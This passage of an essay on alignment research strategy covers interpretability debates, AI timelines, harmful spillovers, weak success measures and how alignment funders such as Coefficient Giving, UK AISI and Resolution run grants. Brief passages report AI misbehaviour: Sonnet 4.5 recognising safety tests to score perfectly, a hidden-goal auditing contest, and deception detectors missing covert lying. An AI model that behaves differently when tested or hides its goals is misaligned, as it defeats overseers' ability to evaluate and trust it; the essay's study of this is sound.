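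The boldest claim for full understanding in 2026 came from Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition, including a well-known example that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019. An image model's representation of cars appeared to be spread across unrelated neurons for dogs, and they took this to be a way of storing cars. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons.

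Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself". In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, about 90 per cent had one main job and about 7 per cent had two related ones. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in an older model were interpretable.

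If Cammarata is right, researchers can study networks directly, and much of the work on sparse autoencoders was a detour. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job. Knowing what each neuron responds to would still leave much to learn about how billions of them combine to make a decision. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in this work. That is evidence of demand for the research, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is true.

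### If time is short

Medical researchers can usually assume that a discovery will still be useful in thirty years. Alignment researchers may have a deadline, because a method for controlling very powerful AI will be much less useful if they find it after the AI has been built.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, say that the deadline could be very close. They all think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised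 by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had reached only about 65 per cent of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A researcher can't plan around one exact date, but can ask how a project would fare under different ones.

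Suppose one project takes a year and is worth 1 if it finishes in time, while another takes five years and is worth 4. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Relaxed forecast | Urgent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one year remains | 95% | 60% |
| Chance that at least five years remain | 60% | 10% |
| Expected value of the one-year project | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Expected value of the five-year project | 2.40 | 0.40 |

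To be the better choice, the long project has to be worth more than about 1.6 times as much as the short one under the relaxed forecast, and more than six times as much under the urgent one. A deadline therefore favours quick, practical work, for the same reason that Manso's researchers shouldn't try a new method just before the end.

But the forecasts are urgent because AI is speeding up research, and it could speed up alignment research too. If both projects took half as long, the short one would need six months and the long one two and a half years. If the urgent forecast gave an 80 per cent chance of having at least six more months and a 25 per cent chance of having at least two and a half more years, the short project would be worth 0.80 and the long one 1.00. A commenter on Gao's post similarly argues that a direction is promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort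 and perhaps a lot of AI labour. The speed-up only helps if people can check what the AI researchers produce. Ngo is hopeful that they can, because a fundamental discovery tends to be simple and to make precise predictions, whereas people have to check complicated engineering line by line.

The Google DeepMind team would prefer short projects even without a deadline, because they think researchers make faster progress when they regularly find out whether they are right. If AGI were twenty years away, they would still want research to pay off within about ten.

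### When a spillover does harm

About half of the patents that resulted from extra NIH funding were for diseases the money wasn't meant for, which a health agency can count as a bonus. But an alignment funder may not want its research to be useful elsewhere, because one obvious use for knowledge about neural networks is to build more powerful ones.

Interpretability research has already led to more capable AI. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, defends the field by listing improvements that came from it. In 2013, two researchers worked out which parts of a picture a network was responding to, and used this to build a record-breaking image classifier. More recently, the discovery of "induction heads", the parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better designs for another type of model. The essay presents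 these as successes, but someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast might see them as harms.

Spillovers therefore weaken a standard argument for curiosity, that the research will eventually prove useful. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post went further and said that curiosity mainly drove AI progress until commercial motives took over. Ngo disagreed about the recent past, arguing that AI researchers had paused the search for understanding to improve performance on measurable tasks.

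A practical purpose doesn't prevent alignment research from speeding up AI development either. Learning from human feedback had a clear theory of change, and it probably did more for the AI industry than any discovery about induction heads, because it made chatbots pleasant to use. If a result saves safety researchers three months of work but brings dangerous systems one month closer, they gain two months. They lose two months if those numbers are reversed, and nobody can estimate either number well for basic research.

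A sensible rule from the forum argument about physics is to ask for a theory of change only when the research could be dangerous. Someone who studies how a small, old model adds numbers could follow their curiosity, but someone studying why certain training methods work so well would have to explain why the benefit to safety is likely to outweigh the danger.

### No agreed measure of success

Structural biologists can see which proteins have no solved structure and how good each solved structure is, but alignment researchers have nothing similar. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding anyone has devised, so researchers have to use weaker measures.

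Weak measures can make poor results look good. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out that replacing part of a language model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's version of them usually made the model much worse at predicting text, comparable to a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported this drop in performance on a scale that made it look small. Nanda replied that nobody knew how to evaluate the quality of sparse autoencoders.

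One reason to use proxy tasks is that a curious researcher without a trusted measure can spend years on something that only seems like progress. But the proxy tasks may also be wrong. The Google DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly plans to lie. Such a detector could get a perfect score and miss every serious deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of the team's approach, calls this the approach's main risk, because the harder people work on a proxy task, the further it may drift from the real goal. The more critical *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a team that pursues both understanding and scores will end up pursuing only scores.

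A funder that paid for lower misbehaviour scores would have seen a perfect result in Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5, but the model had learned to recognise the test. The lack of a good measure is therefore a reason to check work often and in several ways, rather than rely on a single target. It also makes ARPA-E's style of management harder to copy, since ARPA-E can test directly whether a battery holds its charge.

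### A field with few settled methods

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, says interpretability has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. In an older field like physics, young researchers learn which problems are open, which methods to trust and what a good answer looks like, so following their curiosity will usually lead somewhere reasonable. Kuhn was writing about sciences that had reached this stage. Someone new to interpretability has much less guidance, and as Cammarata's essay shows, even the field's founding examples are open to dispute.

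This makes undirected curiosity riskier, but it also makes theories of change less reliable. Any account of how a project will lead to safer AI depends on assumptions about how neural networks work, and experts still disagree about whether single neurons mean anything. Stanley's argument that nobody can recognise the right stepping stones in advance is therefore more convincing for alignment research than for vaccine development.

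The best response to this much uncertainty is to try several approaches. Interpretability looks somewhat like the hard cases in Zollman's model, where there are few groups and noisy evidence, and a field can drop a good method too soon. Two of its leading teams turned away from the goal of full understanding within about a year of each other. Both may be right, but if everyone else follows them, nobody will collect the evidence that could show they were wrong. A commenter on Gao's post made this point when welcoming the different approaches of researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

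Researchers may also lose less by changing direction in a young field. The researchers Myers studied had expensive equipment and decades of specialised knowledge, while few people in interpretability have spent more than several years building up either. Nobody has measured the pivot penalty for this field, but if it is small, researchers can start with a guess and change direction later without losing much.

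### What would count against each side

The best argument for practical work is that it has already fixed a real problem, and there may not be many years left to fix others. That argument would be much weaker if methods chosen because they work on today's models kept failing on the next ones. For example, steering might stop revealing how models behave when they don't suspect a test. People can already learn less from models' written reasoning than they used to, which is an early sign of such failures, although it concerns only one method.

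The best argument for seeking full understanding is that only someone who knows why a safeguard works can tell when it is about to fail. The case would be weaker if researchers still couldn't explain GPT-1 after several more years, or if the strictest scores stayed at zero despite much more effort. It would be weaker still if researchers explained a small model completely but could predict its behaviour in new situations no better than someone who had only read its answers.

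Ngo's view is harder to test, because people can always reinterpret a discovery afterwards. Someone could record researchers' reasons for starting a large number of alignment projects, follow the projects for several years, and ask judges who don't know the reasons to rate the results. If projects that began with a theory of change produced as many fundamental discoveries as those that began with curiosity, Ngo would be wrong that theories of change steer people away from important science.

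The two interpretability camps could compete directly. Anthropic researchers once trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other teams to find it. The Google DeepMind team likes this kind of contest, but notes that some teams succeeded with little more than a clever search, because they had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents. A better version would withhold the data and give the same model to teams with simple practical tools and teams trying to map its circuits. The organisers could repeat the contest with a very different kind of model. If Gao is right, the circuit-mapping teams should lose less of their ability to find the goal when the model changes.

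## How should alignment funders and research organisations be run?

Funders of alignment research are changing their rules while their budgets grow several times over. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects Longview Philanthropy to give $350 million that year and the OpenAI Foundation $250 million, so Coefficient Giving's habits will affect much of the field.

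### Who pays, and on what terms

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research. It listed 21 research areas, marking the funder's favourites and those for which it set a high bar. Applicants first submitted a 300-word summary, and the funder aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project with money from governments, charities and AI companies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applicants competed in the first round. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60 with a budget of £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. It promised another round in the summer of 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely this year.

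Newcomers often enter the field through MATS, a training programme in which fellows work under an experienced mentor for a few months and can apply for an extension. The mentor largely decides what they work on. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a stream in which fellows learn grantmaking by investigating grants, looking for neglected work and drafting parts of future calls for proposals.

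Resolution, a new non-profit, is at the other extreme. Researchers from UK AISI and a smaller group, Timaeus, founded it to work on the theory of alignment. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and Coefficient Giving has given it $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far.

| | Money | Length | Who names the problem | What decides further support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
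| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Usually $50,000 to $5 million per grant | Usually 6 months to 2 years for a single project | The funder lists areas and applicants propose projects | Renewals favour expanding the best performers |
| Coefficient Giving's grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI | Over $70 million and $68 million | 2 and 3 years | Mostly the organisation | The same |
| The Alignment Project | Usually £50,000 to £1 million per project | 4 to 6 months if UK AISI pays, otherwise 6 to 24 | The funders set priorities and applicants propose projects | Extra money is possible but not guaranteed |
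| Google DeepMind's interpretability team | Company budget | About two weeks of exploration, then a test | Researchers, starting from a practical goal | Progress on a proxy task |

Funders vary in how formally they ask for a theory of change. In its call for technical research, Open Philanthropy warned applicants that they might have to connect their proposals to its worries about AI. In its call for AI policy research, it went further and listed theory of change among the judging criteria. UK AISI's staff helped every shortlisted applicant to refine their theory of change.

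### Naming an area or naming a product

The NIH's records suggest that a funder can name a subject without making research noticeably less useful, but the Air Force's contests suggest that specifying the product is riskier. The contests are fairly strong evidence about small defence companies, but AI researchers may respond differently. Most of Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas were broad enough to avoid the risk of specifying a product. For example, Open Philanthropy asked for ways to make a model completely forget dangerous knowledge and left the method to the applicants.

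The list was biased towards areas that Open Philanthropy's evaluators already knew. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligent AI, where applicants would bring their own research agenda. That may be sensible, since a grand theory is hard to judge, but it made the most open part of the call one of the hardest to get money from.

Since then the funder has become more directive. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) explains that Coefficient Giving's AI teams increasingly look for a gap, recruit a founder and help start an organisation to fill it. This approach suits projects that people can describe in advance, such as the scorecard for AI companies that the teams want, better than it suits fundamental research. The teams also closed one call for proposals because they didn't have the staff to run it alongside this work, so a researcher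 with an idea that nobody at the funder has thought of now has one fewer way to ask for money.

A funder that chooses problems also needs to understand them. Some alignment researchers complain that grantmakers rarely study the technical details and judge by superficial markers. A commenter on Jake Mendel's *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) made a more careful version of this complaint after three calls with Coefficient Giving. The commenter thought it could fund work on the hardest parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because most of its grantmakers lacked a technical understanding of them.

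Mendel, who makes these grants, says the job includes reading papers and talking to leading researchers. Most of the work is getting better proposals rather than choosing between the ones that arrive. When Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing power, Mendel encouraged a bigger plan and eventually made a $1 million grant. Gross and Rajashree Agrawal then founded Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove that software is correct.

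A colleague added that without Mendel the organisation would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory. This is a good defence of Mendel, but it also partly supports the complaint, because the organisation must be making fewer and less useful grants in every subject where nobody on the staff is an expert. At the time, three people were investigating technical grants worth over $140 million a year, or nearly $50 million per person.

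One remedy is "regranting", in which a funder lets working researchers give away some of its money. This allows experts who don't want to leave research to use their knowledge to choose grants. They may favour their friends and their own approach, so a funder would need several regranters who disagree with one another.

### How long support should last

The Howard Hughes investigators did very well with long, flexible support, but selection could explain much of their success. Manso's model shows more clearly when grant length should matter, though it is only a model. Suppose that each serious attempt at an alignment problem takes two months. In the earlier example, trying the new method would then be worse than keeping the old one under a four-month grant, which allows two attempts, and equal under a six-month grant, which allows three. Under a two-year grant, which allows twelve, trying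 the new method gives 6.7 successes on average, compared with 6.0 for the old one.

By this reckoning, the four to six months that UK AISI recommends for projects it funds itself is about the length at which an untested approach stops being worthwhile for the researcher. Short projects also leave little time to hire anyone. In UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), one applicant objected that projects were supposed to start about two weeks after the funding decision. The institute answered that teams could include recruitment in their timetable and that the recommended length wasn't a strict limit. But three months of recruitment would take up half of a six-month project.

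The best argument for short grants is that powerful AI may arrive soon. Coefficient Giving takes that possibility seriously but has given Redwood two years of support and Epoch three. It reasons that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, offers one to three years of funding in *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* (2026).

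Established organisations can therefore get years of security, while a small team may get months. Azoulay and Greenblatt's results suggest this could be the wrong way round, because new investigators were generally penalised more for risky work when their grants came up for renewal. But those results are correlations, and funders also have less reason to trust a team they don't know. A funder could give newcomers a short first grant but decide on renewal well before the money runs out, so the team doesn't spend the last months looking for their next jobs.

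### Tight feedback or protected time

Alignment research managers disagree about how soon a project should have to show results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants a result on a proxy task after a short period of exploration. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that AI companies are building superintelligence with fast feedback and plenty of resources, while much rigorous safety research still moves at academic speed. Resolution wants to do rigorous work as fast as the companies do.

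Others want to protect researchers from this pressure. Paras Chopra, who founded the curiosity-driven AI lab Lossfunk, tells new researchers to read everything in their subject and to aim for discoveries instead of papers. One of his examples is Darwin, who waited 20 years to publish because he wanted more evidence. Lossfunk doesn't specialise in alignment, and one reader asked how it would make sure that its discoveries did more good than harm. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* argues that the most productive places strongly encourage unusual ideas, and Ngo has become less confident that Resolution will be a good place for open-ended thinking about alignment.

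Separating feedback from the threat of losing money resolves some of this disagreement. In Manso's model, quick feedback helps exploration, while the threat of dismissal can discourage it. A manager could discuss results every week but decide about salaries every two years. The two sides would still disagree about work that nobody can test early, such as the search for a better definition of deception, because frequent meetings about it may produce only guesses.

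UK AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. Grantees also typically have a monthly call with an assigned expert. If a team can't complete its project, a formal review follows. The funders may then stop paying or ask for some of the money back, unless the team has a valid reason.

These terms protect public money, but a team may fail to finish either because it did very little or because it discovered in the third month that its idea was wrong. The funders could state in advance that a well-supported negative result is a valid reason for not finishing, and keep paying the team's salaries for a few more months. A similar payment encouraged exploration in the lemonade game, though we can't infer from an hour-long experiment how much a funder should pay. The monthly calls should help the expert tell an honest failure from idleness, as ARPA-E's directors can.

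Resolution is better protected. Its grant is $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs, so a negative result wouldn't automatically cost it the second part. It also intends to publicise any evidence that alignment is hard. A large organisation can close a project and move the staff to another, while a researcher with a single grant may lose their income.

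### What to measure

Funders that check for particular results give researchers a reason to keep working towards them. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that staff will review each final report to check whether the team met all the agreed outcomes. This works well if the team promised to build a test for AI models, but badly if it finds something more important halfway through. Such changes of direction are probably common, judging by the NIH grants that Aslan and colleagues studied. The team and its assigned expert could update the agreed outcomes during their monthly calls.

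The institute's rules for choosing projects also favour some kinds of research, because applicants have to pass all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the ability of the team. To be actionable, a proposal should have tangible outputs and outline "pathways for impact". The institute could therefore reject a brilliant idea that has no clear use yet and accept a proposal that is adequate in every respect. It could reserve a few grants for proposals that are outstanding on one criterion and weak on another.

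The interviews with British and Australian academics suggest that some applicants will exaggerate if reviewers reward large promises. A funder could reduce the temptation by asking applicants to name the weakest step in their theory of change and scoring how honestly they deal with it. UK AISI already takes the useful precaution of keeping the experts who help applicants improve their proposals off the panel that judges them.

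Funders also need to measure their own performance. Coefficient Giving treats its rising totals as a sign that it is finding good opportunities, though it insists that impact matters more than the amount it gives. Mendel thinks the technical team tripled its grants in a year without lowering the average impact per dollar, but that is the team's own judgement.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that a few successes can prove the value of its regranting programme, and gives the example of $143,000 that helped to start Timaeus in 2023. Three years later, Timaeus was part of an organisation with a $160 million grant. That grant shows that Timaeus impressed another funder, but not yet that it has made AI safer. As with the Golden Goose stories, we would also need to know what happened to the other grants. A funder could wait three years and then publish a short account of every grant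 it made in a given year, including the failures.

### Spreading people across approaches

The earlier example with 100 researchers showed that a field can gain a lot by moving some people away from the most promising approach. The numbers were invented, so a funder can't use them to choose the right split. But the example suggests that before paying for a tenth team on a popular approach, a funder should ask what the first team on a neglected one would add. Open Philanthropy did something like this in 2025, when it asked for ways to find the concepts inside a network without using sparse autoencoders, the approach most people were already studying.

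Resolution believes that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. It attributes this partly to pressure to do urgent work, and expects to face the same pressure. Its solution is to appoint a handful of research directors who each control the direction, hiring and culture of their own area. One area might be how neural networks learn, and another how people can supervise AI more capable than they are.

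The founders want these groups in one organisation because they expect partial successes in one area to fill gaps in another. They argue that separate organisations might exchange ideas only every six months. If superintelligence arrives in three years, that leaves about six exchanges. In Zollman's model, however, close contact can make everyone abandon a good idea too soon, though this depends heavily on the model's settings. This is a reason to protect the directors' independence, but it gives little reason to house them separately.

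A more serious risk is that one large organisation will take people from the others. Resolution admits that experienced researchers are scarce, that it will compete for them, and that it doesn't currently plan to train people who need much mentoring. It has set aside a small part of its grant for research elsewhere. Someone still has to train newcomers, so programmes like MATS become more valuable as large organisations grow. The field would also be safer with several independent funders, so that if Coefficient Giving's staff misjudge an approach, the researchers working on it can apply elsewhere.

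### When AI systems do much of the research

Resolution plans to have AI systems do much of its work. Its founders point to coding agents, which have improved rapidly since late 2025 and can now run experiments, and to recent mathematical discoveries by AI. They expect to start with people and AI systems building up a large piece of work together, step by step, rather than with full automation.

With AI agents, researchers should lose much less by exploring. In the example based on Manso's model, the researcher lost 0.16 expected successes by trying the new method first. Most of that loss disappears if an AI agent can try the new method while the researcher carries on with the old one. Even a six-month grant could then fund many bold attempts.

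An AI agent that tries a thousand ideas needs a quick way to score them. Counting how many known lies a detector catches is easy, but judging whether researchers are using the right definition of a lie is much harder. Cheap agents will therefore shift research towards measurable questions, and alignment has few measures that people trust.

Scoring so many ideas also lets through many bad ones. Suppose that 10 of the thousand ideas are good, and that a test passes 90 per cent of the good ideas and 5 per cent of the bad ones. About 9 good ideas and 50 bad ones will pass, so only 15 per cent of the ideas that pass are good. If those ideas are then put through a second, independent test of the same quality, about 8 good ideas and 2 or 3 bad ones will pass, and 77 per cent will be good.

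Resolution hopes to use theory as its second test, so that an idea would have to make sense mathematically as well as work in an experiment. How much this helps depends on whether the two tests miss different bad ideas. If both rely on the same wrong assumption about how a model might deceive people, many bad ideas will pass both. Resolution also warns that its proofs will concern simplified cases, and that errors of judgement by AI systems can be very hard to catch. It isn't confident that automation will work in time.

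Funders may need to change what they pay for, because once ideas are easy to generate, the scarce resources are good tests and people who can tell when a test is misleading. A funder could pay one group to design tests and keep them secret from the groups whose agents will take them. It could also reserve some researchers' time for questions whose answers nobody can score yet. Resolution would like to raise at least ten times its original target of $100 million to $150 million if it can successfully explore many lines of research at once. Its funders should ask how many of those lines have produced results that passed an outside check, because agents can keep working on any number of lines whether or not the work is sound.

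Automation can also make harmful spillovers more likely, since a system that speeds up safety research might speed up other AI research. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes this worry among researchers who recently joined Resolution to study the basic theory of agents. Their best guess is that Resolution will make good use of existing AI without doing research that makes AI more capable in general. They are also unsure how much AI will help with their work.

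### A trial of grant length

A funder could test at least one of these choices with a randomised trial. It would choose teams that reviewers consider roughly equal in quality and good enough to fund, then pair them by subject and experience. A coin toss would decide which team in each pair got two years of guaranteed money. The other would get six months, followed by a review every six months that could extend the grant to two years. Both would have the same annual budget and the same monthly conversations with an expert, so the main difference would be how secure the money was.

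The coin toss should come before the teams write their detailed plans. Otherwise the trial couldn't test Ricón's worry that scientists who expect a quick review will propose safer work. The Alignment Project could conveniently do this when it shortlists teams, who then spend several weeks developing a short summary into a full proposal.

Three years after the start, judges who didn't know which team had which grant would score the work separately for originality, rigour and usefulness. The funder could also test whether each team's method still worked on an AI model released after the project ended. The comparison should include every team in the trial, even those that lost their funding after six months. Otherwise the short grants would look better than they were, because only their most successful teams would be left. The funder should also compare results per pound, since the short grants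 would probably cost less in total.

The size of the trial depends on the smallest difference the funder wants to detect. These figures give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Difference between long and short grants | Projects needed in total |
|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation in the judges' scores | About 130 |
| 0.3 standard deviations in the judges' scores | About 350 |
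| 20 per cent of projects produce an outstanding result, instead of 10 per cent | About 400 |

The Alignment Project's first 60 grants would have been too few for a trial, since a trial of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The smallest version would need 130 projects. Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, so it could run that version in a year if a little over half of its grants were suitable. At the Alignment Project's average of £450,000 per grant, the 130 projects would cost about £58 million, but funders would spend most of that on research anyway. A trial large enough to count breakthroughs would probably need several funders.

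Three years is a long time to wait if the urgent forecasts are right, but the funder could get its first results within weeks by having judges compare how ambitious the teams' written plans are. If the teams with guaranteed money proposed no bolder research than the others, that would be some evidence against one of the main arguments for long grants.
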